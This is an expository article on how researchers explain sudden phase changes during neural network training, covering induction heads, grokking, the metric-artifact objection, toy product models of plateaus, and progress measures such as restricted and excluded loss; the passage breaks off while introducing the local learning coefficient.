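# Causal intervention and correlational analysis in explaining sudden changes during neural network training

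## What a sudden change in training is and what it takes to explain one

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. For most of a training run, its performance improves gradually, but sometimes an ability appears within a short window after a long stretch of little visible progress. This is called a phase change (many papers say "phase transition"), and the flat stretch before it is called a plateau. To explain phase changes, researchers either measure what happens inside the model during training, or alter the model or its training and see how this affects the phase change.

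A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is a clear case. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model on short sequences. Each sequence contains a picture of a handwritten character, its label, a second character, its label, and then one of the two characters again. The model has to give the last character's label. The basic setting has 50 characters and five labels, paired at random in each sequence, so the model can only find the answer in the sequence itself, not by memorising which label goes with which character.

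The model first learns that the answer must be one of the two labels shown to it and gives both about equal probability, so it is right about half the time. Guessing among all five labels would be right 20% of the time. Its accuracy stays near half for a while, then rises to 99.99% within a short window. By then it can also handle characters and pairs of labels that did not appear in training.

The same history shows in the loss, the number that training is meant to lower. Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. It is zero when the model gives the right answer a probability of 1. On the plateau it is log 2, about 0.69, the value for an even split between two labels. Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction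 that lowers it. Researchers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at particular moments in training, so that they can examine the model before, during and after the drop.

Grokking is a different kind of sudden change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes it as a model reaching low loss on its training examples early but beginning to generalise to unseen inputs only after much more training. The usual example is arithmetic with remainders, where accuracy on unseen sums stays near chance for many steps and then rises sharply. In the character task the training loss itself gets stuck, whereas in grokking it is already low and the delay shows only on examples held back for testing.

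### The circuit that forms

An induction circuit appears in the character model during the drop, and a few facts about transformers are enough to understand it. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, here, characters and labels) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its results to it.

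Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query from the residual stream, and it computes a key and a value for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that key's position. The head then averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position.

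In the sequence "A B C A B ?", the sensible continuation is C. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also carries the information "preceded by B". In the second layer, an induction head's query at the final B matches the key at C, because that key reflects the preceding B. The value at C carries C itself, which the head copies into the output, so the model predicts C. In the character task, the same mechanism finds the label that followed the earlier copy of the last character. Singh and colleagues break the circuit down further, into five computational steps.

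The induction-head circuit needs two layers in a standard transformer. A single head computes its attention to a token from that token and the current one. It can't use what came before the attended token unless a head in an earlier layer has already copied that information into the token's representation. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training and, as this limit implies, found no induction heads in the standard one-layer models.

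Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning, which is getting better at a task from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. They measured it as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. A model that makes good use of the extra text has a lower loss at the later token, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. The language and type of document are usually clear by token 50, so the score mostly leaves out what a model gains from recognising them. They acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

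In their models with more than one layer, the score changes abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before that window, the later token's loss is less than 0.15 nats below the earlier one's (a nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). Afterwards the gap is about 0.4 nats and stays there for the rest of training. Induction heads form in the same window, and the overall loss curve shows a small bump. For the large models, this happens 1 to 2% of the way through training.

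### Is the suddenness real?

Some reported jumps are products of the way researchers score the answers. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this case about abilities that seem to appear abruptly as models get larger. Suppose that an answer consists of *L* tokens and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then

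$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L \times \text{loss per token}}$$

With a five-token answer, a steady rise in *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 takes accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. A gradual improvement looks like a take-off. (The errors are not in fact independent, as the paper concedes, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.)

The evidence for this explanation is good. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs from the GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems, counting wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers, and the apparent jumps became smooth improvement. Using larger test sets, they also found that the smaller models, which had appeared to score zero, were scoring above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics: exact match with the target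 text, and multiple-choice scoring that gives credit only when the right option gets the highest probability.

This result is about models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one model. Anyone who sees a benchmark score jump during training should check a continuous metric before looking for a mechanism.

The character model passes that check easily. Its answer is a single label rather than a long string, and the plateau and drop appear in the loss, which improves with any increase in the probability of the correct label. The in-context learning score is also based on loss, as the difference between two loss values.

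Evidence from larger models is more mixed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters during training. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed near 25% until the general training loss fell to about 2.2, then rose as the loss fell further. The probability of the correct option, a continuous metric, followed the same pattern. This result is a reasonable reply to the claim that thresholds vanish under continuous metrics, but it is weaker evidence for sudden change, because performance climbs gradually past the threshold. A second continuous metric, the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), was already falling before the threshold.

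Another reply comes from losses on individual examples. Olsson and colleagues looked at single tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage, became much easier for the model to predict during the phase change. "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This evidence is anecdotal, as they acknowledge, but an induction head would produce both shifts. Barez and colleagues summarise a more systematic study by Chang and colleagues (2024), which traced one million held-out tokens through five training runs and found sudden rises and falls in the loss of individual tokens, at consistent points across the runs.

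Such changes can go unnoticed because many sharp drops at different times average into a smooth curve. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of the language model BERT, describes a case in which performance on phrases changes abruptly while the overall validation loss declines smoothly.

Even the loss curve for a single example can be too coarse to show a sudden change. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained two three-layer models, one with 9 million parameters on addition and one with 40 million on Wikipedia text. When they grouped the Wikipedia examples by their ordinary loss curves, they saw sudden changes only very early in training. They found later changes after splitting each example's loss into the parts due to movement along particular directions in weight space. In the addition model, this method also revealed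 the skill of carrying a digit. In one group of examples, 97% involved a carry, whereas no group based on the ordinary curves had much more than half.

They count hidden breakthroughs by finding the point where each curve bends most strongly and checking whether it comes after the overall loss has flattened. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the count measures timing and provides little evidence of sharpness, which has to be judged from the curves themselves.

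The metric objection explains away some reported jumps but not others, as Barez and colleagues also conclude. But a continuous metric can only show that the model's behaviour changed quickly, and the parts responsible may have been growing slowly before that.

### Three questions about one event

Once a phase change has survived this check, there are three things one might want to know about it, and discussions often run them together:

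- Which components does the model use now?
- Did the formation of those components produce the change?
- Why did the change come at that point in training?

Researchers usually find out what a model uses now by ablation. They remove a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to a typical value, to see what depends on it. Singh and colleagues ablated the eight heads in the second layer of their finished character model one at a time. Removing head 3, the strongest induction head and the first to emerge, lowers accuracy by about 1%. Removing any other head barely lowers it.

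Ablating Head 3 has little effect because the finished model has spare heads. Head 3 reaches 98% with the other seven heads switched off, and those seven reach about the same without it. The ablation therefore doesn't show that Head 3 had little to do with the phase change, since heads that are redundant at the end of training may not have been redundant when the loss fell.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the ability had collapsed without Head 3, that would have shown that the finished model depends on the head, but not that the head's formation caused the ability, since the head might have taken over a job that something else did first. Such changes do happen during training. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that carry out an algorithm change while the algorithm persists, and other work in which induction heads later turn into heads of a different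 type. In the character model, the first-layer heads contribute directly to the answer early in training, but by the end, cutting that direct route lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

To learn whether a component's formation mattered, researchers have to interfere with that formation. Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout, once for each of the eight heads. Every version reached near-perfect accuracy on the training task, but later than the full model did. The extra heads are therefore not needed to learn the task, but they speed up learning.

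"Cause" is too imprecise a word for results like these. Barez and colleagues call a component *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. For changes that unfold over time, it is also useful to call a cause *rate-setting* if it affects when the change happens but not whether it happens.

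By these definitions, Head 3 is not necessary in the finished model, but it is close to sufficient among the second-layer heads (it still relies on the first layer for its input). During training, any one second-layer head is sufficient for learning the task, and the other seven are rate-setting. A claim about a component's role is incomplete unless it specifies the finished model or the learning process, because the role can differ between them.

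The data can also affect when a sudden change happens. When Singh and colleagues raised the number of characters or the number of labels, the phase change still happened, but later. Olsson and colleagues checked that the window in their language models did not coincide with a scheduled change in the training settings, which rules out that explanation of its timing. The data could still partly explain why the models shared a window, because all of them saw the same tokens in the same order, except in the runs that varied the dataset.

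If a change to training delays an ability beyond the end of the run, the result looks the same as if the change had prevented it. A cause that only affects how quickly the ability develops can therefore be mistaken for one that is necessary, and distinguishing the two requires a longer run.

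## Why parts learned together can produce a sudden drop

Neither half of an induction circuit is likely to lower the loss much by itself. The previous-token head copies information that the model doesn't use until an induction head exists, and the induction head has nothing to match until that copying happens. This suggests a general theory of phase changes for abilities that depend on the product of several parts. Gradient descent may learn each part smoothly when the others are in place. When it has to learn them all at once, the loss may plateau for a long time and then drop suddenly.

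### The three-vector loss

Singh and colleagues put this theory into a toy model, extending one that Jermyn and Shlegeris built from two vectors in 2022. The extended model has three vectors, **a**, **b** and **c**. Multiplying one entry from each gives a three-way table of products, and training adjusts the vectors until the table matches the one produced by three target vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf a,\mathbf b,\mathbf c)=\frac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{true}b_j^{true}c_k^{true}-a_ib_jc_k\right)^2$$

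When all three vectors are trained, the loss stays on a long plateau and then drops. Singh and colleagues clamped **c**, holding it at its final value throughout training while gradient descent trained the other two. Learning was faster, but the phase change remained. When they clamped both **b** and **c**, the phase change disappeared and the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve from the start.

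The plateau comes from the origin, the point where all three vectors are zero. Networks usually start with small weights, so training begins close to it. The origin is a saddle point, meaning that the gradient there is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The gradient is zero because the derivative with respect to any entry of **a** contains a factor $b_jc_k$, and the derivatives for the other two vectors contain similar products. If all three vectors move a small distance ε towards their targets, the loss falls by an amount proportional to ε³. If **a** moves the opposite way while the other two move as before, the loss rises by about the same amount.

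This saddle is flatter than the one in the two-vector model. With two vectors, some second derivatives at the origin are nonzero, and a small step of size ε can lower the loss in proportion to ε². With three, every second derivative is zero as well, and the loss falls only in proportion to ε³. For targets of size 1 and a step of 0.01, the loss falls by about one ten-thousandth with two vectors and one millionth with three. Singh and colleagues argue that each additional part makes the saddle harder to escape.

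### A worked example with three numbers

A simpler version, with single numbers instead of vectors, can be solved by hand. The calculation is an illustration and not a result from their paper. The loss is

$$L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$$

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. It changes each part at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss, so that

$$\frac{da}{dt}=bc\,(1-abc)$$

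and likewise for *b* and *c*. Every free part starts at 0.01 and any other part stays at 1.

When only *a* is free to change, the equation is $da/dt=1-a$. The gap between *a* and 1 shrinks exponentially, as $0.99e^{-t}$, so *a* reaches 0.9 at $t=\ln 9.9\approx2.3$.

With *a* and *b* free, the two stay equal because they start equal. Call their common value *x*, so that $dx/dt=x(1-x^2)$. Their product $u=x^2$ then follows the logistic equation $du/dt=2u(1-u)$, and the time for *x* to go from 0.01 to 0.9 is

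$$t=\frac12\left[\ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]_{0.0001}^{0.81}\approx\frac{1.45+9.21}{2}\approx5.3$$

With all three free, $dx/dt=x^2(1-x^3)$, which gives

$$t=\int_{0.01}^{0.9}\frac{dx}{x^2(1-x^3)}=\int_{0.01}^{0.9}\left(\frac1{x^2}+\frac{x}{1-x^3}\right)dx\approx98.89+0.65\approx99.5$$

Almost all of that time comes from the $1/x^2$ term, which is large only while *x* is small.

| Free parts | Each free part reaches 0.9 | Product reaches 0.1 | Product reaches 0.9 |
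|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The last two columns show that the product takes about two time units to climb from 0.1 to 0.9 in all three cases. Adding parts hardly changes how long the drop lasts, but it lengthens the wait beforehand, so the drop looks sudden by comparison.

The wait also depends heavily on the starting value. Starting the three parts at 0.02 instead of 0.01 roughly halves the wait, to about 49.5 time units, whereas with two parts the same change shortens it by only 0.7. So in this model, a modest change at initialisation can greatly shift when a phase change happens without altering what the network eventually learns.

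We can't assume these proportions hold for a real transformer. Singh and colleagues trained theirs with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Without noise in the gradients, Adam would move each part at a nearly constant speed from the start, and the product would take about half as long to reach 0.1 as to reach 0.9. The plateau would still exist but would be much shorter.

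### What clamping and checkpoint measures recover

Suppose a researcher has only the saved checkpoints from the three-part run and wants to know how *a* developed. One obvious progress measure is the loss after setting *b* and *c* to 1 in each checkpoint, which is $\frac12(1-a)^2$.

| Time | Training loss | Loss with *b* and *c* set to 1 | 1/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 50 |
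| 90 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 10 |
| 95 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 5.0 |
| 98 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| 99.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.1 |

This measure starts to move earlier than the training loss, but it also changes little for 90 time units and then falls abruptly. Singh and colleagues found the same in their vector model, where a phase change appeared in both the corresponding measure and the squared cosine between **a** and its target, which measures how well the two directions agree.

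The measure is correct for that run, because *a* did grow abruptly in it. But it doesn't show that *a* would have grown smoothly if *b* and *c* had been in place from the start. The clamped run shows this, because *b* and *c* are already finished while *a* develops. This difference is Singh and colleagues' main reason for preferring clamping, which they went on to apply to a real transformer.

Their criticism holds for the measures they tried, but not for every measure one could compute from checkpoints. In the three-part run,

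$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac1a\right)=-\frac1{a^2}\frac{da}{dt}=-(1-a^3)$$

which stays very close to −1 while *a* is small. So 1/*a* falls almost linearly, from 100 to 50 to 10 at times 0, 50 and 90. Someone with checkpoints from the first half of the run could extend the line and predict a drop at around time 100, while the training loss still looked flat. The clamped run offers no such forecast. It is over in 2.3 time units, and its curve contains no information about how long the three parts take together.

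We know to use 1/*a* here only because we know the equation. With two parts, the logarithm of *a* changes linearly, and if the parts start at different values, neither quantity necessarily does. A researcher could still try several transformations on early checkpoints. If 1/*a* changed linearly and the logarithm didn't, that would be some evidence of three interacting parts, though it wouldn't identify the other two.

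### Modes in deep linear networks

Researchers studied plateaus like these in simpler networks before transformers existed. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe and colleagues analysed deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Such a network can only compute a linear function, but its training is nonlinear because that function depends on the product of the weight matrices. They derived exact solutions with long plateaus followed by rapid transitions, similar to those in simulations of nonlinear networks.

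A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, called modes, each with a strength. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes how a deep linear network learns these modes one at a time, and *Ray Interference* (2019), a paper on plateaus in reinforcement learning, notes that such networks learn the strongest mode first.

If the target in the two-part calculation is *s* instead of 1, the product *u* follows $du/dt=2u(s-u)$. Starting from *u* = 0.0001, a mode of strength *s* = 1 reaches half its final size at time 4.6, and a mode of strength *s* = 0.5 does so at time 8.5, so the loss drops twice.

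In this calculation, the weaker mode doesn't depend on the stronger one. Each has its own product of weights, and the weaker one is learned later because its gradient is smaller. A sequence of drops in a loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the later abilities build on the earlier ones. The parts of an induction circuit, by contrast, are factors of the same product, so progress on one speeds up the others.

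The same behaviour appears in more general settings. *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (2021) analyses models that approximate a table of numbers by a sum of products. The three-vector loss is a case with one product. When training starts near zero, each component changes slowly while it is small and faster once it is large. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) uses a model built from products to derive formulas for when each of several skills suddenly appears.

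*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* proves a similar result for simplified transformers with diagonal attention matrices and small initial weights. The loss stays level while the weights are close to a saddle point, and then the weights escape quickly. Each escape raises their rank (roughly, the number of independent directions they use) by at most one. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) complicates the general picture by finding several learning regimes for sums of products. The regime depends on the scaling of the parameters, the number of factors in each product and the model's symmetries.

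A plateau doesn't prove that parts are multiplying, either. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) treats linear networks as only one of several theories of plateaus, and cites work in which plateaus also occur in kernel ridge regression, which is linear in the parameters it fits and so doesn't multiply them together. Some plateaus occur because the components of the target take very different times to learn.

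### An induction head reduced to three quantities

The toy models assume that a circuit behaves like a product. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a two-layer transformer and derives a small set of quantities that govern its training. The task has the same form as the character task, but with *N* item–label pairs instead of two. Items, labels and position markers are random vectors of length *D*.

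The simplified transformer has one attention head per layer, no value matrices, and a single matrix in place of the separate query and key matrices. Each layer appends its results to the residual stream instead of adding them, so different kinds of information never overlap. That leaves $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 when *D* is 32.

Muşat and colleagues prove that training can reach only a 19-dimensional part of this space, whatever the values of *D* and *N*. The proof needs three assumptions:

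- All the weights start at exactly zero.
- Each step uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution, without sampling noise.
- The data distribution stays the same when one rotates the items and labels together, or rotates the position markers.

Rotating the data leaves its distribution unchanged, so by symmetry it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. A rotation would alter most matrices, so the gradient can contain only the few patterns that no permitted rotation changes. These are multiples of the identity matrix and of one fixed matrix that relates an item's position marker to its label's. Weights that start at zero fit this pattern, and every update preserves it. This leaves three coefficients in the first layer, twelve in the second and four in the output. When the team trained the model on random batches instead, its final weights had the predicted structure,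 with some noise.

Only three of the 19 quantities become large. Muşat and colleagues label them α, β and γ, and together they form an induction head. α makes each label attend to the item just before it, β makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item, and γ sends that label to the output.

That observation is correlational, so they also retrained the model with the other 16 quantities fixed at zero. With *D* at 32 and 16 pairs in the context, the drop looked much the same and came slightly earlier. So the three quantities are enough for the induction head to form in this model, and the others don't speed it up.

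To calculate when the head forms, they need further assumptions. Only α, β and γ can change, they follow gradient flow from zero, all the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the correct pair is always the last one. The loss then has an exact formula:

$$L=\gamma^2\frac{s^2+2N-1}{(s+2N-1)^2}-\frac{2\gamma s}{s+2N-1}+1,\qquad s=\exp\left(\frac{\beta e^\alpha}{e^\alpha+2N-2}\right)$$

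Muşat and colleagues count a quantity as having emerged once it reaches ½. They prove that for long enough contexts γ emerges first, then β, then α, so the circuit forms from the output backwards. γ takes a time proportional to *N*, the number of pairs, while β and α, and so the whole head, take a time proportional to *N*². Doubling *N* should make the head take about four times as long to emerge.

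The order depends on how much each part can help before the others have formed. Without useful attention, the second layer averages everything in the context. That average contains a little of the correct label, so copying it to the output helps slightly, and γ grows. Attending to the right label then helps slightly too, because even an untrained first layer mixes some of each item into its label. This signal is of order 1/*N*, and the second layer's averaging dilutes it, making the gradient on β of order 1/*N*². The gradient on α is proportional to β, so α can grow only after β does.

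In the three-vector model, **a**, **b** and **c** would never move if they started at exactly zero. Here γ starts to grow at once, and in the formula its growth alone lowers the loss from 1 to only $1-1/(2N)$, or about 0.97 for 16 pairs. The loss then levels off, but the gradient on β is still about $1/(2N^2)$, so the model is on a very gentle slope, not strictly at a saddle point. The plateau ends because each part makes the next one easier to learn. Reddy had already proposed a similar sequence of nested steps in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023).

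Muşat and colleagues' timing experiments agree with the predicted scaling, but they keep most of the theory's assumptions, including the three-quantity restriction, the zero start and the last-pair rule. They also use a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.5 for α and β to separate the two more clearly. The experiments therefore test the mathematics more than its relevance to ordinary training. A more standard two-layer transformer, trained from random weights with separate query, key and value matrices, learned a similar induction head, but the theorems don't cover how that head formed.

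### The claim that circuits earn no partial credit

In both the product model and Muşat and colleagues' transformer, parts grow because each small improvement brings a small benefit. In *The Kinetics of Training*, a single-author preprint that has not been independently replicated, Dong (2026) makes the more radical argument that a circuit with all but one of its parts right gives no benefit, and that the last missing parts have to line up in one chance event.

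The main evidence from language models is an ablation test on Pythia, a public family of models with many saved checkpoints. The test covers seven capabilities at three model sizes. Under partial credit, Dong expects ablating one part to leave 50 to 83% of the capability, as it would if two to six parts contributed equally. In the 32 cases that could distinguish the hypotheses, the median remaining was 17%, and Dong counts all 32 against partial credit. Ablating a random head outside the circuit left the capability intact.

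The way Dong selects the parts weakens this result. A component counts as a part only if ablating it alone destroys the capability at a checkpoint taken just after the capability forms. This excludes heads that contribute partially, so the definition alone makes a low figure likely.

Even a clean result would not show how the circuit formed. Setting *a* to zero in the finished three-part model reduces the whole product to zero, so a test on the outcome would find no partial credit for *b* and *c*. Yet all three parts grew steadily throughout the plateau, without any chance event.

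A second result has the same problem. Dong reports that, in small transformers trained on an artificial task, a five-part circuit missing three parts takes only 1.19 to 1.37 times as long to complete as a three-part circuit missing all three. The product model predicts a ratio close to 1, because a part whose value is already 1 drops out of the equation.

Dong's case is stronger for tasks such as parity, where the model must determine whether certain bits contain an odd number of ones. Knowing all but one of those bits doesn't help predict the answer, so the task guarantees that partial progress earns no reward. Whether circuits in language models are like this is an empirical question. Dong accepts that parts form early if they are useful on their own, limits the claim to the final step, and says that the chance-event theory relies on a mathematical premise that nobody has proved for transformers.

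## Progress measures read from saved checkpoints

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of a progress measure in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, using parity, the task that best suits Dong's argument. Their networks receive *n* random bits and have to learn the parity of a fixed set of *k* of them, with no indication of which bits matter. With almost every architecture they tried, the error hardly changed for a long time and then dropped quickly. They wanted to know whether gradient descent was searching at random during the plateau or making progress that the error didn't show.

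A progress measure is a number computed from a model's internals at successive checkpoints to track how far a mechanism has formed. Researchers usually work out how the finished model solves the task, choose a number that captures how well that mechanism works, and then compute it at earlier checkpoints. Barak and colleagues started from a theory of the training process instead.

### Progress on parity before the error falls

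The times at which their networks succeeded are already evidence against random search. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million training runs did. Widening the network should also speed up a random search, since each extra neuron is another chance to find the answer, but beyond a certain width the extra neurons stopped helping. Runs that started from the same initial weights but used different random examples took similar amounts of time, whereas runs from different initial weights took quite different times.

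Their explanation is that the gradient favours the relevant bits long before the network can predict anything. A small example, not taken from their experiments, illustrates this. Each of five bits is +1 or −1, and the parity is the product of the first two, which are the relevant bits. A single neuron whose weights all equal 1 outputs the sum of the five bits if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is minus the parity times the output. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the gradient is −3/16 for each of the first two weights and +1/16 for each of the other three. One step of gradient descent therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the rest, even though this neuron can't compute the parity.

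As the problem grows, the difference between relevant and irrelevant weights shrinks roughly as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and detecting it takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples. This difference weakens Dong's argument even where it is strongest, because training can push the weights towards the right bits even though partial knowledge of them still doesn't improve predictions. Barak and colleagues' proof for standard networks requires large batches and a special initialisation, so the evidence for small batches is experimental.

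Their main progress measure is the largest change in any single weight since training began:

$$\rho(t)=\max_i |w_i(t)-w_i(0)|$$

The measure grows gradually during the plateau and behaves differently when the network trains on random labels. But it is crude, because it shows that training is consistently strengthening something without showing what. The interpretation comes from the theory of the gradient.

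The team also analysed a network that multiplies *k* linear functions, much like the product models discussed earlier. When *k* is at least three and the input has many bits, the network's error is at least 49% for nearly all of training.

### Restricted and excluded loss

The backwards recipe works best when researchers understand the finished mechanism completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reached that understanding for a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set), with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. It soon got every training example right, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000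 epochs.

The finished model treats numbers as angles. For a frequency *k*, it represents *a* by the cosine and sine of $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$. Adding angles wraps around a circle just as remainders do, so the model can add *a* and *b* with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

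It then compares the angle of the sum, $\theta=w_k(a+b)$, with the angle of each candidate answer *c*, and scores the candidate by the cosine of the difference:

$$\cos(\theta-w_kc)=\cos\theta\,\cos w_kc+\sin\theta\,\sin w_kc$$

This score equals 1 only for the correct remainder. With a single frequency, the margin would be tiny because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The main model adds the scores from five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which peak together only at the right answer.

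Nanda and colleagues checked this account with ablations. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss substantially, and removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%.

They turned these ablations into two progress measures. A Fourier transform over all pairs of inputs splits the logits *z* into a constant $z_0$, a part $z_{key}$ and a remainder $z_{rest}$. The key part consists of 20 products of waves in *a* and *b*, four for each key frequency, from which the model builds $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. The paper defines the two losses in words. In symbols, with $\ell$ for the usual loss on one example,

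$$L_{restricted}=\operatorname{mean}\ \ell(z_0+z_{key})$$

$$L_{excluded}=\operatorname{mean}_{train}\ \ell(z-z_{key})=\operatorname{mean}_{train}\ \ell(z_0+z_{rest})$$

Restricted loss is low when the Fourier mechanism can do the task alone. Excluded loss, computed only on training examples, is low when the model can fit those examples without that mechanism. A memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them should raise its loss only slightly. If excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays flat, the model has started to use the Fourier mechanism on examples it had memorised.

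| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Falls on training pairs, stays high on test pairs |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat on both |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly on test pairs |

The table shows that the general mechanism begins to form about 8,000 epochs before the test loss drops. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the drop comes when weight decay removes the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the answers on unseen pairs. The sum of squared weights fits this account because it falls during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup.

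Each value of the two losses comes from an ablation at one checkpoint, so it is good evidence of what the model relied on at that epoch. The curves alone are weaker evidence of what moved the model from one phase to the next. To explain those transitions, the paper also uses separate training runs, in which the network never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. The hidden progress is not perfectly smooth, since the restricted loss bends where the test loss starts to drop.

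### From addition to other groups

Nobody could have computed these two losses during the original run, because the key frequencies weren't known until it ended. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply to one task and can't be used to predict when the change will happen. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) addressed the single-task limitation by studying other groups. A group is a set of operations in which combining any two gives another member of the set. Addition with remainders is one example, and S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, is another.

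The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained learned to represent each operation as a matrix, multiply two matrices, and score each candidate answer by a sum of diagonal entries that is largest for the correct one. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case. Chughtai and colleagues constructed versions of restricted and excluded loss for S₅ and found the same three phases, though they partly overlapped. The method therefore extends at least to closely related tasks.

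The particular measure is harder to reuse, even between runs on the same task, because a restricted loss designed for one run could miss the mechanism that forms in another. S₅ has several suitable families of matrices, and across 50 random seeds the networks learned different families, in different numbers and not always in the same order. In the main run, the network first learned a family that records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even, at around epoch 250, and then a richer family at around epoch 50,000.

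Restricted loss can also miss part of the mechanism it was designed to measure. For transformers trained on addition modulo 118, the average test loss over four seeds was below one millionth, but the average restricted loss was about 0.26. So in at least one of those models, the components the researchers had identified were clearly not enough to reproduce its performance.

### Induction heads and coincidence in time

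Large language models are too complicated for this kind of complete analysis, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as one if it shows the attention pattern described earlier and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The tokens are random so that the model can't have learned the sequence from its training data. Researchers can score both properties at every checkpoint without knowing the rest of the circuit.

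These scores are the basis for the shared window described earlier, which is the first of six arguments in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads". The paper rates its ablations of small models without MLP layers (the layers that process each position separately) as strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. For large models, it rates the evidence as medium and correlational, and warns that the correlation could be confounded.

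The formation of a previous-token head could be a common cause of induction heads and better in-context learning. Once it forms, any head in a later layer that can use information about the preceding token may start to improve. Induction heads would then appear at the same time as better in-context learning even if other heads produced much of the improvement. Saving checkpoints more often wouldn't remove this problem, because both effects could follow the shared cause equally quickly.

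Correlational measures can still lead to a theory that makes testable predictions. Reddy's account of nested steps came from such measures, which led to a small model of an induction head. Muşat and colleagues describe this model as having three parameters and setting the attention scores directly. Unlike a matching pair of curves, a model like this predicts what would happen if one of the steps were already complete.

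### Measures that need no known mechanism

Most abilities have no finished analysis to work back from, so some researchers use general measures of the network or its behaviour and look for points in training where these change.

The local learning coefficient measures how flat the loss is around a checkpoint. Take all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and let *V*(ε) be the volume they fill. For small ε, ignoring a slowly varying factor,

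$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

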